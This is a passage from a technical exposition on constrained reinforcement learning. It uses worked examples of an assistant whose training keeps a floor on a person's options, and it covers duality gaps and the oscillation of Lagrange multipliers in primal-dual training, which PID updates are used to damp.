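*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) gives a shorter proof for a single agent. The Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure when λ is fixed, and linear in λ when the occupancy measure is fixed. Both range over convex sets, so by a classical minimax theorem the maximum and minimum can be swapped. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) restates the result for long-run averages, but also proves that knowing the optimal multiplier may not be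 enough to identify the optimal policy.

The argument is easier for a language model that gives one response to each prompt, because expected rewards are linear in the response probabilities. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) treats this case, with one learned reward to maximize and another to keep above a minimum. The objective also includes a penalty for moving away from an initial model, which keeps the problem concave, so the duality gap is still zero under Slater's condition.

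### What the optimal multiplier measures

The slope of the trade-off curve is the change in task reward for each bit added to the floor. Between 1 and 3 bits, the curve in the two-action example is P(c) = 12 − 2c, so each extra bit lowers the task reward by 2 points, which is why the optimal multiplier is 2. If a designer knows that the option score reads 0.3 bits too high and raises the floor from 2.5 to 2.8 bits to compensate, the assistant loses 0.6 points.

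Slater's condition also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. Suppose a policy beats the floor by a margin ξ and earns a task return of J. Its Lagrangian at λ* is at least J + λ*ξ, and no Lagrangian at λ* exceeds P*, so

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{P^* - J}{\xi}$$

The open action has J = 6 and ξ = 0.5, so the bound is (7 − 6)/0.5 = 2, which is exact. A designer who doesn't yet know P* can use the highest possible reward, 10, instead and get a bound of 8. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this kind to confine the search for λ to a finite interval.

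The cruder bound gets looser as the floor approaches the highest achievable value. With a floor of 2.99 bits, the margin is only 0.01 and the bound becomes 400, although the true multiplier is still 2. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the margin in a related way for programs that have only partial information about the state and must rely on a limited history. Such a program can tighten its constraint to allow for the missing information. A wide margin keeps the multiplier small, which limits how much reward can be lost by tightening.

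A designer can check Slater's condition by training an assistant to maximize the option score and ignore the task. If the best possible policy for that goal doesn't score above the floor, no policy does. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* bases its check on a similar policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimated value on the constrained reward. When the score is estimated, errors in the estimate can make the check wrong.

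### When a neural network represents the policy

The proof allows the policy to be any rule, but in practice the policy is usually a neural network. The occupancy measures that a network can produce need not form a convex set, so a duality gap can appear.

Paternain and colleagues prove a second theorem that limits the loss. Suppose that for every possible policy, some setting of the network's weights comes within ε of it in every state, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between action probabilities. Small differences build up over time, but the two occupancy measures still differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With returns and scores averaged per step, the loss is then at most

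$$\bigl(B_R + \lambda_\varepsilon B_O\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here B_R and B_O are the largest possible sizes of the task reward and the option score, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a floor raised slightly, by B_O ε/(1 − γ). This result comes from approximating the best policy for the higher floor with the network. The approximation error can use up at most the added margin, so the network still meets the original floor.

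Paternain and colleagues' conclusion that using a network loses almost nothing depends on the horizon. With rewards of up to 10, scores of up to 3 bits, and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.001 means the theorem raises the floor from 2.5 to 2.8 bits and allows a loss of up to 1.6 points, which is a lot when the best return is 7. If ε is 0.01, the floor rises by 3 bits, to a level no policy can reach, and the bound becomes useless. These are worst cases, and a network could represent the 75% mix almost exactly. But for a long task, the theorem gives a useful bound only if the network is extremely accurate.

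Many networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumption. As Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, a typical network for continuous control outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. If the distribution is a single bell curve, it cannot represent a policy that turns sharply left 25% of the time and sharply right 75% of the time. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the theorem to risk-averse objectives, and has to assume that some setting of the network meets the constraint.

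Paternain and colleagues also measured the gap in a small grid world, where a program had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal. The shortest route used the unsafe bridge, which the program was required to avoid with 99% probability. When the team found the best policy for each multiplier exactly, the gap effectively vanished. They then grouped grid cells so that the policy had to treat all the cells in a group alike. Larger groups gave larger gaps, and with very large ones, the program could not learn a successful policy.

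Guarantees about the policy that training produces can have stricter requirements. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes methods that end with a single policy instead of a mixture of all the policies seen in training. For a standard restricted class of policies, its guarantee of a final error of ε requires the class's approximation error to be at most of order ε⁴, so halving the final error requires the approximation to be about 16 times as accurate. Earlier guarantees in the paper's comparison required powers of ε between 6 and 16.

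### Floors at the limit and beyond it

In the two-action example, no policy gives the person more than 3 bits. The table shows how the dual function changes as the floor approaches and passes that limit.

| Floor | Dual function: the larger of | Optimal multiplier | Best task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | 10 + 0.5λ and 6 + 2.5λ | 0 | 10 |
| 2.5 bits | 10 − 1.5λ and 6 + 0.5λ | 2 | 7 |
| 3 bits | 10 − 2λ and 6 | any value from 2 up | 6 |
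| 3.5 bits | 10 − 2.5λ and 6 − 0.5λ | none | no policy qualifies |

With a floor of 0.5 bits, even the shortcut gives the person more than required, so the price is zero.

With a floor of exactly 3 bits, only the policy that always takes the open action qualifies, and no policy exceeds the floor. Slater's condition therefore fails, but the duality gap is still zero. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program, and linear programs have no gap as long as some policy qualifies. However, the optimal multiplier is no longer bounded. The dual function is flat from λ = 2 upwards, so a multiplier of 1,000 is as good as 2, and nothing in the dual problem brings a large multiplier back down.

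With infinitely many actions, an optimal multiplier may not exist. Suppose the assistant sets a dial *x* between 0 and 1, which earns 6 + 4x points and leaves the person 3 − 2x² bits. The dial matches the open action at x = 0 and the shortcut at x = 1. Only x = 0, which earns 6 points, meets a floor of 3 bits. For λ of 1 or more, the Lagrangian is highest at x = 1/λ and the dual function is 6 + 2/λ, which approaches 6 as λ grows but never reaches it. The practical harm is small, since at λ = 100 the person already has 2.9998 bits.

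A floor of 3.5 bits causes a more serious problem because no policy can meet it. Once λ exceeds 2, the assistant always takes the open action, but the person still falls half a bit short, so the update rule keeps raising λ for as long as training lasts. In this example, the person at least gets the most options available. In a larger problem, the task reward becomes negligible as λ grows, and the assistant ends up maximizing only options, with the interference in people's choices that a floor was supposed to avoid.

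A designer may not realize that a floor is out of reach. In the earlier example of a person who often picks the wrong item from a long menu, no single menu could provide 2.5 bits, so a floor at that level would make the multiplier grow without bound. A multiplier that keeps climbing is a sign that the floor may be unreachable, but it can also mean that training has been slow to find a policy that meets the floor.

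### When the assistant may not randomize

An optimal policy for a constrained problem generally has to randomize. Some designers prefer to avoid this, particularly where safety is at stake, so they allow only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

In the two-action example, this leaves two policies. Always taking the shortcut breaks the 2.5-bit floor, so the assistant must always take the open action, which earns 6. The dual function doesn't change, because for every λ one of these two policies already attained the maximum. Its minimum is still 7, so the gap is 1.

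The size of the gap depends on the floor. With deterministic policies, the trade-off curve steps down from 10 to 6 as soon as the floor exceeds 1 bit, while the dual value follows the straight line 12 − 2c. The gap is almost 4 points just above 1 bit and shrinks to zero at 3 bits. Finding the best deterministic policy is also hard in general. Rozada and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the problem is NP-complete for finite states and actions, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

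Memory can replace most of the randomness. If the state includes a counter, the assistant can take the shortcut every fourth round and the open action in the other three. With γ = 0.99 and the shortcut last in each group of four, the person gets slightly more than 2.5 bits, and the assistant earns 6.98.

Rozada and colleagues prove that the gap disappears in continuous environments where no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. This condition is common in physical systems with continuous noise. For example, each round might come with an irrelevant temperature reading that is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. An assistant that takes the shortcut whenever the reading is in the lowest quarter of that range follows a deterministic rule but takes the shortcut 25% of the time, because the reading serves as a random number.

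### When mixing policies changes the score

The proof requires the option score of an averaged policy to equal the average of the individual policies' scores. This fails for channel capacity in the earlier two-button example, where the assistant can pass on the person's choice or reverse it.

If the assistant reverses the choice with probability *q* and doesn't tell the person when, the capacity falls from 1 bit to

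$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This is 0.53 bits at q = 0.1, 0.19 bits at q = 0.25, and zero at q = 0.5. The Heitzig–Potham measure with ζ = 2 falls further, from 1 bit to −1 bit at q = 0.5.

In general, channel capacity is convex in the channel. No matter how the person chooses among actions, a mixture of two channels carries no more information than the average of the two, and often less. As a result, the trade-off curve may no longer be concave. A concave score would not cause this problem, because a mixture would then give the person at least the average.

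This does not always produce a gap. If the assistant could only pass on the person's choice or reverse it, with a fixed reward for each, it could always use the more rewarding rule. A gap appears when the assistant has a reason to mix rules. Suppose following the person's choice earns 6 points, deciding the outcome by an unannounced coin toss earns 10, and the floor is 0.5 bits. If following were worth a fixed 1 bit and the coin toss a fixed 0, the assistant could follow the person half the time and earn 8 points on average. But a person who cannot tell which presses count gets only 0.19 bits from that mixture. To reach 0.5 bits, the assistant must follow the person in 78% of rounds, which earns only 6.88 points on average.

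The dual function is the larger of 10 − 0.5λ and 6 + 0.5λ. Its minimum is 8, at λ = 4, so the duality gap is 1.12. At λ = 4, always following the person and always tossing the coin both give a Lagrangian of 8, while the 78% mixture gives 6.88. No multiplier makes the mixture the best choice. A method that settles on a single policy maximizing the Lagrangian therefore either loses 0.88 points of reward or leaves the person with no say.

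The assistant can close this gap by announcing before each press whether it will follow the person's choice, which makes the announcement part of the state. States where it follows the person are worth 1 bit and the others 0, and these values no longer depend on the mixture. Following the person half the time then gives 0.5 bits on average and earns 8 points.

### When several assistants randomize separately

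A person may have several assistants, and the result for one assistant does not carry over to a group. Chen and colleagues proved that a gap can appear when several agents work towards a shared goal but each makes its own random choices. The occupancy measures such a group can produce do not form a convex set. One of their examples has a gap of 3/4.

The two-action example shows why. Suppose two assistants must coordinate. If both take the open action, they earn 6 points and leave the person 3 bits. If both take the shortcut, they earn 10 points and leave 1 bit. If they act differently, they earn no points and leave no bits. With shared random numbers, they could both take the open action in 75% of rounds and both take the shortcut in the rest, which averages 7 points and 2.5 bits. If each draws its own random numbers, they often choose different actions, and the best they can do while meeting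 the 2.5-bit floor is to take the open action every time and earn 6 points. The dual value is still 7, so the gap is 1.

Chen and colleagues show that a gap appears exactly when every optimal joint policy requires this kind of coordination. Here, a random signal that both assistants can see would remove the gap.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

A designer who doesn't know exactly how the world will respond may want the floor to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this requirement can create a duality gap even with a single agent and fixed scores.

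The example has two states. Each step in the first state gives a task reward of 1, and each step in the second gives a constraint score of 1. The score could stand for a person's options. In the first state, one action always keeps the agent there, and the other moves it to the second state with a probability known only to lie between 25% and 75%. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first. The discount factor is 0.5.

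The worst case for the task is a 75% chance of moving, because the agent then spends more time away from the reward. The worst case for the constraint is a 25% chance. The return and the score are therefore computed under different transition probabilities, which give different occupancy measures, so the averaging step in the proof no longer works.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22, but they calculate it for a floor of 1, which no policy in the example can meet because none can guarantee a total score above 2/9. Their conclusion still holds for a floor that can be met. With a floor of 0.1, their formulas give a best guaranteed return of 1.727, from taking the uncertain action about 42% of the time, and a dual value of 1.755. The gap is 3/110, about 1.6% of the return.

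The timing of the randomness matters here too. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that restores a zero duality gap by having the agent randomly pick a deterministic policy at the start of each round and follow it throughout. In their example, the agent would commit to the uncertain action in 45% of rounds, just meet the floor of 0.1 on average, and earn 1.755, the full dual value. Ma and colleagues regard this as a different problem from the standard one.

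Ma and colleagues propose dropping the multiplier. Their algorithm improves the constraint score when it is too low and otherwise improves the task return, while keeping track of the best qualifying policy so far. In a grid world where the ground could be slippery, it learned a longer and safer route, while a method that ignored the uncertainty took the shortest one. But that method didn't use a multiplier either, so the experiment shows the value of planning for the worst case, not how much a duality gap hurts performance in practice. Ma and colleagues also note that a primal-dual method may still reach the best policy when the gap is positive.

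## The training loop and why its multiplier oscillates

When the duality gap is zero, some multiplier balances the task against the person's options with no loss. A primal-dual method searches for that multiplier while it trains the policy. The multiplier often climbs too high, falls too low and climbs again, and the person's option score swings with it. This can happen because the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other when the multiplier crosses a threshold, or because each of the two adjusts too late to changes in the other.

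### The loop

The basic algorithm needs a starting policy, a starting multiplier λ, the option floor *c* and a step size η. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of rounds and record the task reward and option score in each.
2. Average the recorded option scores to get an estimate, Ĵ_O.
3. Add η times the shortfall, *c* − Ĵ_O, to the multiplier. If the result is negative, set the multiplier to zero:

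$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - \hat{J}_O)\bigr)$$

4. Improve the policy on the weighted reward R + λO with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Without the cutoff at zero, a long run of scores above the floor could make the multiplier negative, and the assistant would earn reward for taking options away.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses essentially this loop for a cost with a ceiling, but divides the weighted objective by 1 + λ because a large multiplier can otherwise cause drastic changes in the policy. The division doesn't affect which policy is best. At λ = 2, it puts a third of the weight on the task and two thirds on the constraint.

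They also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost. A single network that predicts their weighted total becomes inaccurate whenever the multiplier changes, and the multiplier may change quickly.

The loop takes only a few lines of code. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the SafePO software library, sets the multiplier's starting value to 0.001 and its step size to 0.035. Because the starting value is so close to zero, training begins almost as if there were no constraint.

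### Why proofs use a slow multiplier

Step 3 moves the multiplier downhill on the dual function D(λ) if the policy is the best one for the current multiplier. But one round of improvement seldom finds that policy, so the shortfall is usually measured on a different one and may move the multiplier in the wrong direction.

Convergence proofs avoid this by assuming that the policy changes much faster than the multiplier. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2005 proof by Borkar that works this way. The policy has practically settled before the multiplier changes noticeably, so the measured shortfall moves the multiplier in the right direction.

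This is convenient for the proof, but a slow multiplier can leave the person short of options for a long time. As long as the multiplier never reaches zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past shortfalls:

$$\lambda_T = \lambda_0 + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(c - \hat{J}_{O,t}\bigr)$$

In the two-action example, the optimal multiplier is 2. The multiplier rises from 0.1 to 2 once the shortfalls add up to 1.9/η bits, where η is the step size. Each round of shortcuts adds 1.5 bits, so this takes just over three such rounds with a step size of 0.4 and about 127 with a step size of 0.01. Stooke and colleagues likewise point out that, under the slow updates the proofs require, a policy may break its safety-cost limit many times before the penalty takes full effect.

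### Switching between extremes

Suppose step 4 always finds the exact best policy for the current multiplier. In the two-action example, the assistant then always takes the shortcut when λ is below 2 and the open action when λ is above 2. A round of shortcuts raises the multiplier by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and a round of open actions lowers it by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The table shows what happens when the multiplier starts at 0.1.

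| Round | Multiplier | Action | Option score | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Shortcut | 1 bit | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Shortcut | 1 bit | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | Shortcut | 1 bit | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 | Shortcut | 1 bit | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | Open action | 3 bits | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.3 | Open action | 3 bits | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | Open action | 3 bits | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.9 | Shortcut | 1 bit | 2.5 |

From round 5 on, the multiplier cycles through 2.5, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, and the assistant takes one shortcut in every four rounds. Over a full cycle, the person averages 2.5 bits and the assistant averages 7 points, the same as the optimal mix. Over the first 100 rounds, the person averages 2.44 bits because of the extra shortcuts at the start.

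Yet none of the policies in the cycle is the optimal mix. At λ = 2 the two actions tie, so every mix is equally good and nothing leads the optimizer to pick 75%. At any other multiplier, one of the two extremes is strictly better. The average over training can therefore match the optimal mix even though no single policy does, which makes it harder to choose a policy to deploy.

Changing the step size doesn't help. With a step of 0.04, the multiplier's swing shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, but the person's score still jumps between 1 and 3 bits, and the assistant takes the shortcut in all of the first 32 rounds. With a step of 4, the multiplier ranges between 0.1 and 6.1, and the assistant still takes the shortcut in one of every four rounds. Making the multiplier move more slowly than the policy doesn't help either, because exact optimization is already the extreme case of this.

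The switching does not occur when the best policy changes smoothly with the multiplier. In the earlier dial example, the best setting is 1/λ for any λ of 1 or more. With a floor of 2.5 bits and a step of 0.4, the multiplier settles at 2 and the dial at 0.5. Near that point, each round removes about 20% of the remaining error.

### Lag between the policy and the multiplier

In practice, a training program improves the policy a little at a time. Let *p* be the share of rounds in which the assistant takes the open action. The average reward is 10 − 4p, and the average score is 1 + 2p bits, so the Lagrangian is

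$$L(p, \lambda) = 10 - 4p + \lambda\,(2p - 1.5)$$

Its slope with respect to *p* is 2λ − 4, and the shortfall is 1.5 − 2p. If the policy follows the slope at a speed *a* and the multiplier follows the shortfall at a speed *b*, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = a\,(2\lambda - 4), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(1.5 - 2p)$$

Neither changes at p = 0.75 and λ = 2, which is the optimum. To see what happens elsewhere, differentiate the first equation and substitute the second:

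$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} = 2a\,\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -4ab\,(p - 0.75)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with no friction, so the share of open actions keeps oscillating around 75% and the swings never shrink. The angular frequency is 2√(ab), and a full cycle takes π/√(ab) units of time.

Suppose a = b = 0.05, each update takes one unit of time, and training starts at the correct multiplier of 2 but with only 55% open actions. A cycle then takes about 63 updates. The share of open actions swings between 55% and 95%, the option score between 2.1 and 2.9 bits, and the multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2. The person's options are below the floor for half of every cycle.

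The multiplier overshoots because it rises while the score is below the floor. It therefore peaks just as the score gets back to the floor, when the assistant already takes enough open actions. The high multiplier keeps increasing the share of open actions, so the score rises above the floor. The surplus then lowers the multiplier, which reaches its lowest point just as the score returns to the floor, so the score falls below the floor again. Starting from the correct multiplier didn't prevent this oscillation, because the policy was wrong and its shortfall moved the multiplier away from the correct value.

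Real training takes finite steps, which can make the swings grow. Let *u* = *p* − 0.75 and *v* = λ − 2. If the program updates *p* and λ simultaneously from their old values, *u* becomes u + 2av and *v* becomes v − 2bu. The quantity bu² + av² measures the size of the swing. It stays constant in continuous time, but each simultaneous update multiplies it by 1 + 4ab.

The swing grows because the continuous path is a closed loop around the optimum, and each finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the loop. With a = b = 0.05, the swing grows by about 37% per cycle. An assistant that starts at 55% open actions falls to about 48% one cycle later. The growth stops only when the share reaches 0% or 100%, or the multiplier reaches zero.

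The loop described earlier updates the multiplier first and then uses the new value to improve the policy. In this example, that order stops the oscillation from growing, but doesn't end it. If the estimated option score is one batch out of date, however, the swings grow at the same rate as with simultaneous updates. Averaging scores over several past batches to reduce noise introduces this kind of delay.

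Lag is a familiar problem in safe reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the multiplier trails behind rapid changes in the policy, so the penalty is first too weak and then too strong. The paper studies a harder version, in which a neural network gives every state its own multiplier. An overshoot in one state can then spread to similar states because the network generalizes. A designer who replaces the single option floor with a floor in every state could face the same problem.

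### Where friction comes from

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, analyzed these dynamics in 1988. They considered the problem of minimizing a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. The variables *x* move downhill on f + λg, while λ rises at the rate *g*. Combining the two rules gives

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

Dots mean rates of change over time, ∇g is the gradient of the constraint, and ∇² is a matrix of second derivatives. The last term on the left acts as a spring that pulls *x* towards the constraint, and the matrix *A* acts as friction.

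Platt and Barr define an energy for this system as half the squared speed plus half of g². The energy falls at the rate ẋᵀAẋ. If the variables stay bounded and *A* is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction, the energy decays to zero and the system comes to rest on the constraint.

In the two-action example, the reward and the option score are both linear in *p*, so their second derivatives are zero and nothing damps the oscillation. Platt and Barr had a similar problem when they used their method to recover a pattern of ones and zeros from a noisy signal. The objective was linear, and the program kept oscillating until they added a quadratic penalty.

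The dial example does have friction, because its option score is curved. With a floor of 2.5 bits, a small deviation *u* from the best setting obeys

$$\ddot{u} + 8a\,\dot{u} + 4ab\,u = 0$$

The spring term is the same as in the two-action example, but the middle term removes energy. If *b* is no more than 4a, the dial returns to its best setting without oscillating. A faster multiplier makes the dial move back and forth in smaller and smaller swings.

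Representing the policy with a neural network does not damp the oscillation. At λ = 2, every mix of the two actions has a Lagrangian of 7, so the objective is flat however the network encodes the mix. In any CMDP whose best policy has to randomize, the policies in the mix likewise have the same Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. Only the shortfall then moves training towards the right proportions, and its effect is delayed because it acts through the multiplier.

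Platt and Barr also point out that multiplying the constraint by a constant changes how fast the system oscillates but not the solution. In the two-action example, measuring options in natural units instead of bits multiplies every score by 0.69. If *a* and *b* stay the same, the oscillation frequency falls to 69% of what it was.

### The multiplier as an integral controller

Like a thermostat, the multiplier is a controller meant to hold a measured quantity near a target. Stooke and colleagues identify its standard update as integral control, in which the controller's output depends on the sum of past errors, because the multiplier is a running total of past shortfalls.

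A running total can keep the multiplier above zero when the present shortfall is zero. In the two-action example, the multiplier has to stay at 2 even once the option score is at the floor. A rule that used only the present shortfall would drop the multiplier to zero as soon as the assistant met the floor, and the assistant would go back to shortcuts.

The disadvantage is that a running total lags behind the error. It keeps rising until the error changes sign, so if the error follows a smooth wave, the total follows the same wave a quarter of a cycle later, which engineers call a 90-degree phase shift. Stooke and colleagues observed this while training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's costs and multiplier both oscillated throughout, which they regard as typical of a badly tuned integral controller. To correct this, they add terms for the current error and its rate of change.

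A designer can plot the option score and the multiplier together and use the phase shift between them to diagnose the oscillation. If the multiplier peaks as the score rises through the floor, lag is the likely cause. If the score jumps between two levels whenever the multiplier passes a particular value, switching is more likely.

### Oscillations in simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals or press buttons in an arena containing hazards. Touching a hazard adds to a cost, and the constraint caps the total cost of a 1,000-step episode. With the standard update, costs oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the environments.

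They then tried a wide range of step sizes for the multiplier on a difficult task for the four-legged robot, with a cost limit of 50. As the step size went up, the oscillations became smaller and faster until they disappeared. But at the largest step sizes, the robot earned less reward.

To find out why, Stooke and colleagues compared two step sizes, 0.001 and 0.1, on another task with the same robot. The larger step size controlled the cost quickly but gave lower returns in the long run. Over the first 500 policy updates, its multiplier swung so widely that training alternated between optimizing almost entirely for reward and almost entirely for cost. They conclude that these swings caused the lower returns, because a steadier multiplier let the robot improve at its task in every update.

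The spring equation explains part of this pattern. If the multiplier starts with an error of *v*, the share of open actions swings by v√(a/b) on either side of 75%, so a faster multiplier keeps the person's options steadier. But if the share starts with an error of *u*, the multiplier swings by u√(b/a), so a faster multiplier swings more. The equation doesn't explain why the oscillations vanished at high step sizes, since it includes neither friction nor noise.

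*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy too cautious. The right step size depends on the scale of the rewards, so a designer has to choose it again when that scale changes. When Stooke and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 10, training behaved as if they had divided the multiplier's settings by 10. In the two-action example, rewards of 100 and 60 would raise the optimal multiplier to 20. With a step of 0.4, the assistant would then take the shortcut for the first 34 rounds instead of the first four.

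Other methods oscillate less. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a standard multiplier method with constrained policy optimization, which tries to keep every policy update close to the cost limit. Both oscillated, but the multiplier method spent more of its training far above the limit and far below it. So the swings reduce reward as well as safety.

Ji and colleagues also saw more oscillation in navigation tasks, which involve a lot of chance, than in tasks where a robot only limits its speed. Chance affects the multiplier through the estimated score. In the two-action example, the estimate from a batch of 100 rounds with 75% open actions is typically off by 0.09 bits. Without friction, such errors act as random pushes on the spring and, on average, make the swings larger over time.

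### Too few options during training

For an option floor, overshoot means the person has too few options during part of training. The first overshoot comes from the low starting multiplier. Spoor and colleagues found that a policy with an automatically updated multiplier first increases its reward and only later adjusts to meet the limit. An assistant trained this way would learn high-reward shortcuts first and learn to leave options open later.

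Later overshoots can also take up a lot of training. Spoor and colleagues trained a simple robot on four navigation tasks and counted violations after the cost first reached its limit. With the standard update, between 21% and 47% of the remaining time steps were in violation. The worst tasks came close to the 50% expected from an oscillator without friction.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, counted violations over the whole of training, including the initial approach to the limit. The standard multiplier update gave violation rates between 55% and 81% for four reinforcement learning algorithms on two tasks. Spoor and colleagues used different robots and tasks, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much the initial approach adds to the violation rate.

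Whether violations during training matter depends on where the training takes place. Spoor and colleagues question whether they should be the main concern, since multiplier methods only aim to approach the limit in the long run and a designer can pick a good policy from the training run afterwards. This is reasonable if the assistant trains in a simulator, where a simulated person loses nothing by having 1 bit of options for a few thousand rounds. Stooke and colleagues set a stricter goal, that the policy should ideally respect the limit at every iteration. An assistant that learns while working with real people needs something closer to this goal, because a person with too few options this week doesn't benefit when someone else has more than enough next week.

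A designer can reduce the first overshoot by starting with a high multiplier. The cruder bound calculated earlier for the two-action example shows that the optimal multiplier is at most 8. If training starts at 8 with a step of 0.4 and exact policy optimization, the assistant takes the open action for about 30 rounds, which leaves the person with 3 bits but earns 6 points per round instead of the optimal 7. The multiplier then enters the usual cycle, in which one round in four leaves the person with 1 bit.

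Irreversible losses are worse, because they can also make the multiplier respond to a shortfall that the assistant can no longer repair. Simulated tasks usually reset after every episode, but the purchase of a non-refundable ticket is permanent. Suppose the shortcuts in the first four rounds permanently remove 1 bit from every later option score. The open action then leaves the person 2 bits, so the floor of 2.5 is out of reach, and the multiplier grows without bound, as it does with any unreachable floor.

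## Damping the multiplier with PID and related updates

To reduce the multiplier's lag, Stooke and colleagues make it depend on how far the person's option score is below the floor now and how fast the score is falling, as well as on the sum of past shortfalls. This proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update adapts a widely used method of automatic control. It removed most of the oscillation in simulated-robot experiments, but it has more settings to tune, and later benchmarks found less consistent benefits.

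### The rule for a floor

Stooke and colleagues wrote their rule for a cost with a ceiling. For an option floor *c*, the program does the following after each batch of rounds:

1. Subtract the measured score from the floor to get the present shortfall, Δ = c − Ĵ_O.
2. Add Δ to a running sum, *I*. If the result is negative, set *I* to zero.
3. Measure how far the score has fallen since the previous batch, and call this ∂. If the score has risen, set ∂ to zero.
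4. Combine the three numbers, using fixed weights called gains:

$$\lambda = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\bigr)$$

When K_P and K_D are zero, this is the standard update with step size K_I. The table shows the rule applied to four separate moments in training, with a floor of 2.5 bits and gains K_P = 1, K_I = 0.4 and K_D = 5.

| Moment | Score, before and now | Δ | I | ∂ | Multiplier |
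|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the floor, falling | 3.0, 2.8 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Below the floor, falling | 2.4, 2.2 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Below the floor, recovering | 2.2, 2.4 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| At the floor, steady | 2.5, 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |

The derivative term acts before the score falls below the floor. When the score drops from 3.0 to 2.8 bits, the standard update would leave the multiplier at zero, but the PID rule raises it to 0.7. The term does not respond to rises in the score, because lowering the multiplier during a recovery would slow the recovery.

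The proportional term depends on the current shortfall, so it shrinks as soon as the shortfall does, while the integral term is still growing.

The integral term has to stay. With the proportional term alone, the multiplier reaches the required value of 2 only if the shortfall is 2/K_P. At K_P = 4, the person would stay half a bit below the floor forever. At K_P = 1, the required shortfall would be 2 bits, but even constant shortcuts produce only 1.5, so the assistant would never take the open action. Control engineers call this lasting shortfall a steady-state error. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, tried proportional control alone on a simulated car with a cost limit, and they attribute the car's poor rewards to this kind of error.

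### How much damping stops the oscillation

Without friction, the share of open actions in the two-action example swings around 75% indefinitely. To see what a proportional term does, let K be its gain and *b* the speed of the integral term, and ignore the cutoffs at zero. The multiplier then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = b\,(1.5 - 2p) - 2K\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The policy still follows dp/dt = a(2λ − 4). Combining the two equations, and writing *u* for p − 0.75, gives

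$$\ddot{u} + 4aK\,\dot{u} + 4ab\,u = 0$$

The spring term, 4ab, is the same as before. The proportional term contributes friction of 4aK. A spring stops oscillating when the square of its friction is at least four times its stiffness, so the condition is (4aK)² ≥ 16ab, or

$$K \ge \sqrt{b/a}$$

With a = b = 0.05, the threshold is K = 1. Suppose training starts with 55% open actions and the integral part of the multiplier at 2. Without damping, the person's shortfalls total 8 bits in every cycle. With K = 1, the share of open actions reaches 75% after about 10 updates, peaks near 78% and settles back. The shortfalls then total about 1.5 bits over all of training.

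The resting point is 75% open actions and a multiplier of 2 for every value of K. Damping changes how the assistant reaches the floor but doesn't change what the floor requires. Even after it has fully settled, the assistant leaves the person with 1 bit in a quarter of rounds.

Raising the gain too far slows convergence. At K = 5, part of the error shrinks by only about 1% per update, compared with roughly 10% at K = 1, because the strong damping also slows the final approach to the floor. Because updates are discrete, a gain above about 10 makes training unstable in this example, with each correction larger than the error before it.

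While the score is falling, the derivative term divides the policy's speed by 1 + 4aK_D, so with K_D = 5 the score falls half as fast. The term adds no friction here, and on its own it would make the drops slower but no smaller. In the general case, Stooke and colleagues find that it weakens both the spring and any existing friction, and adds a force that depends on how the constraint curves. They warn that this may cause instability.

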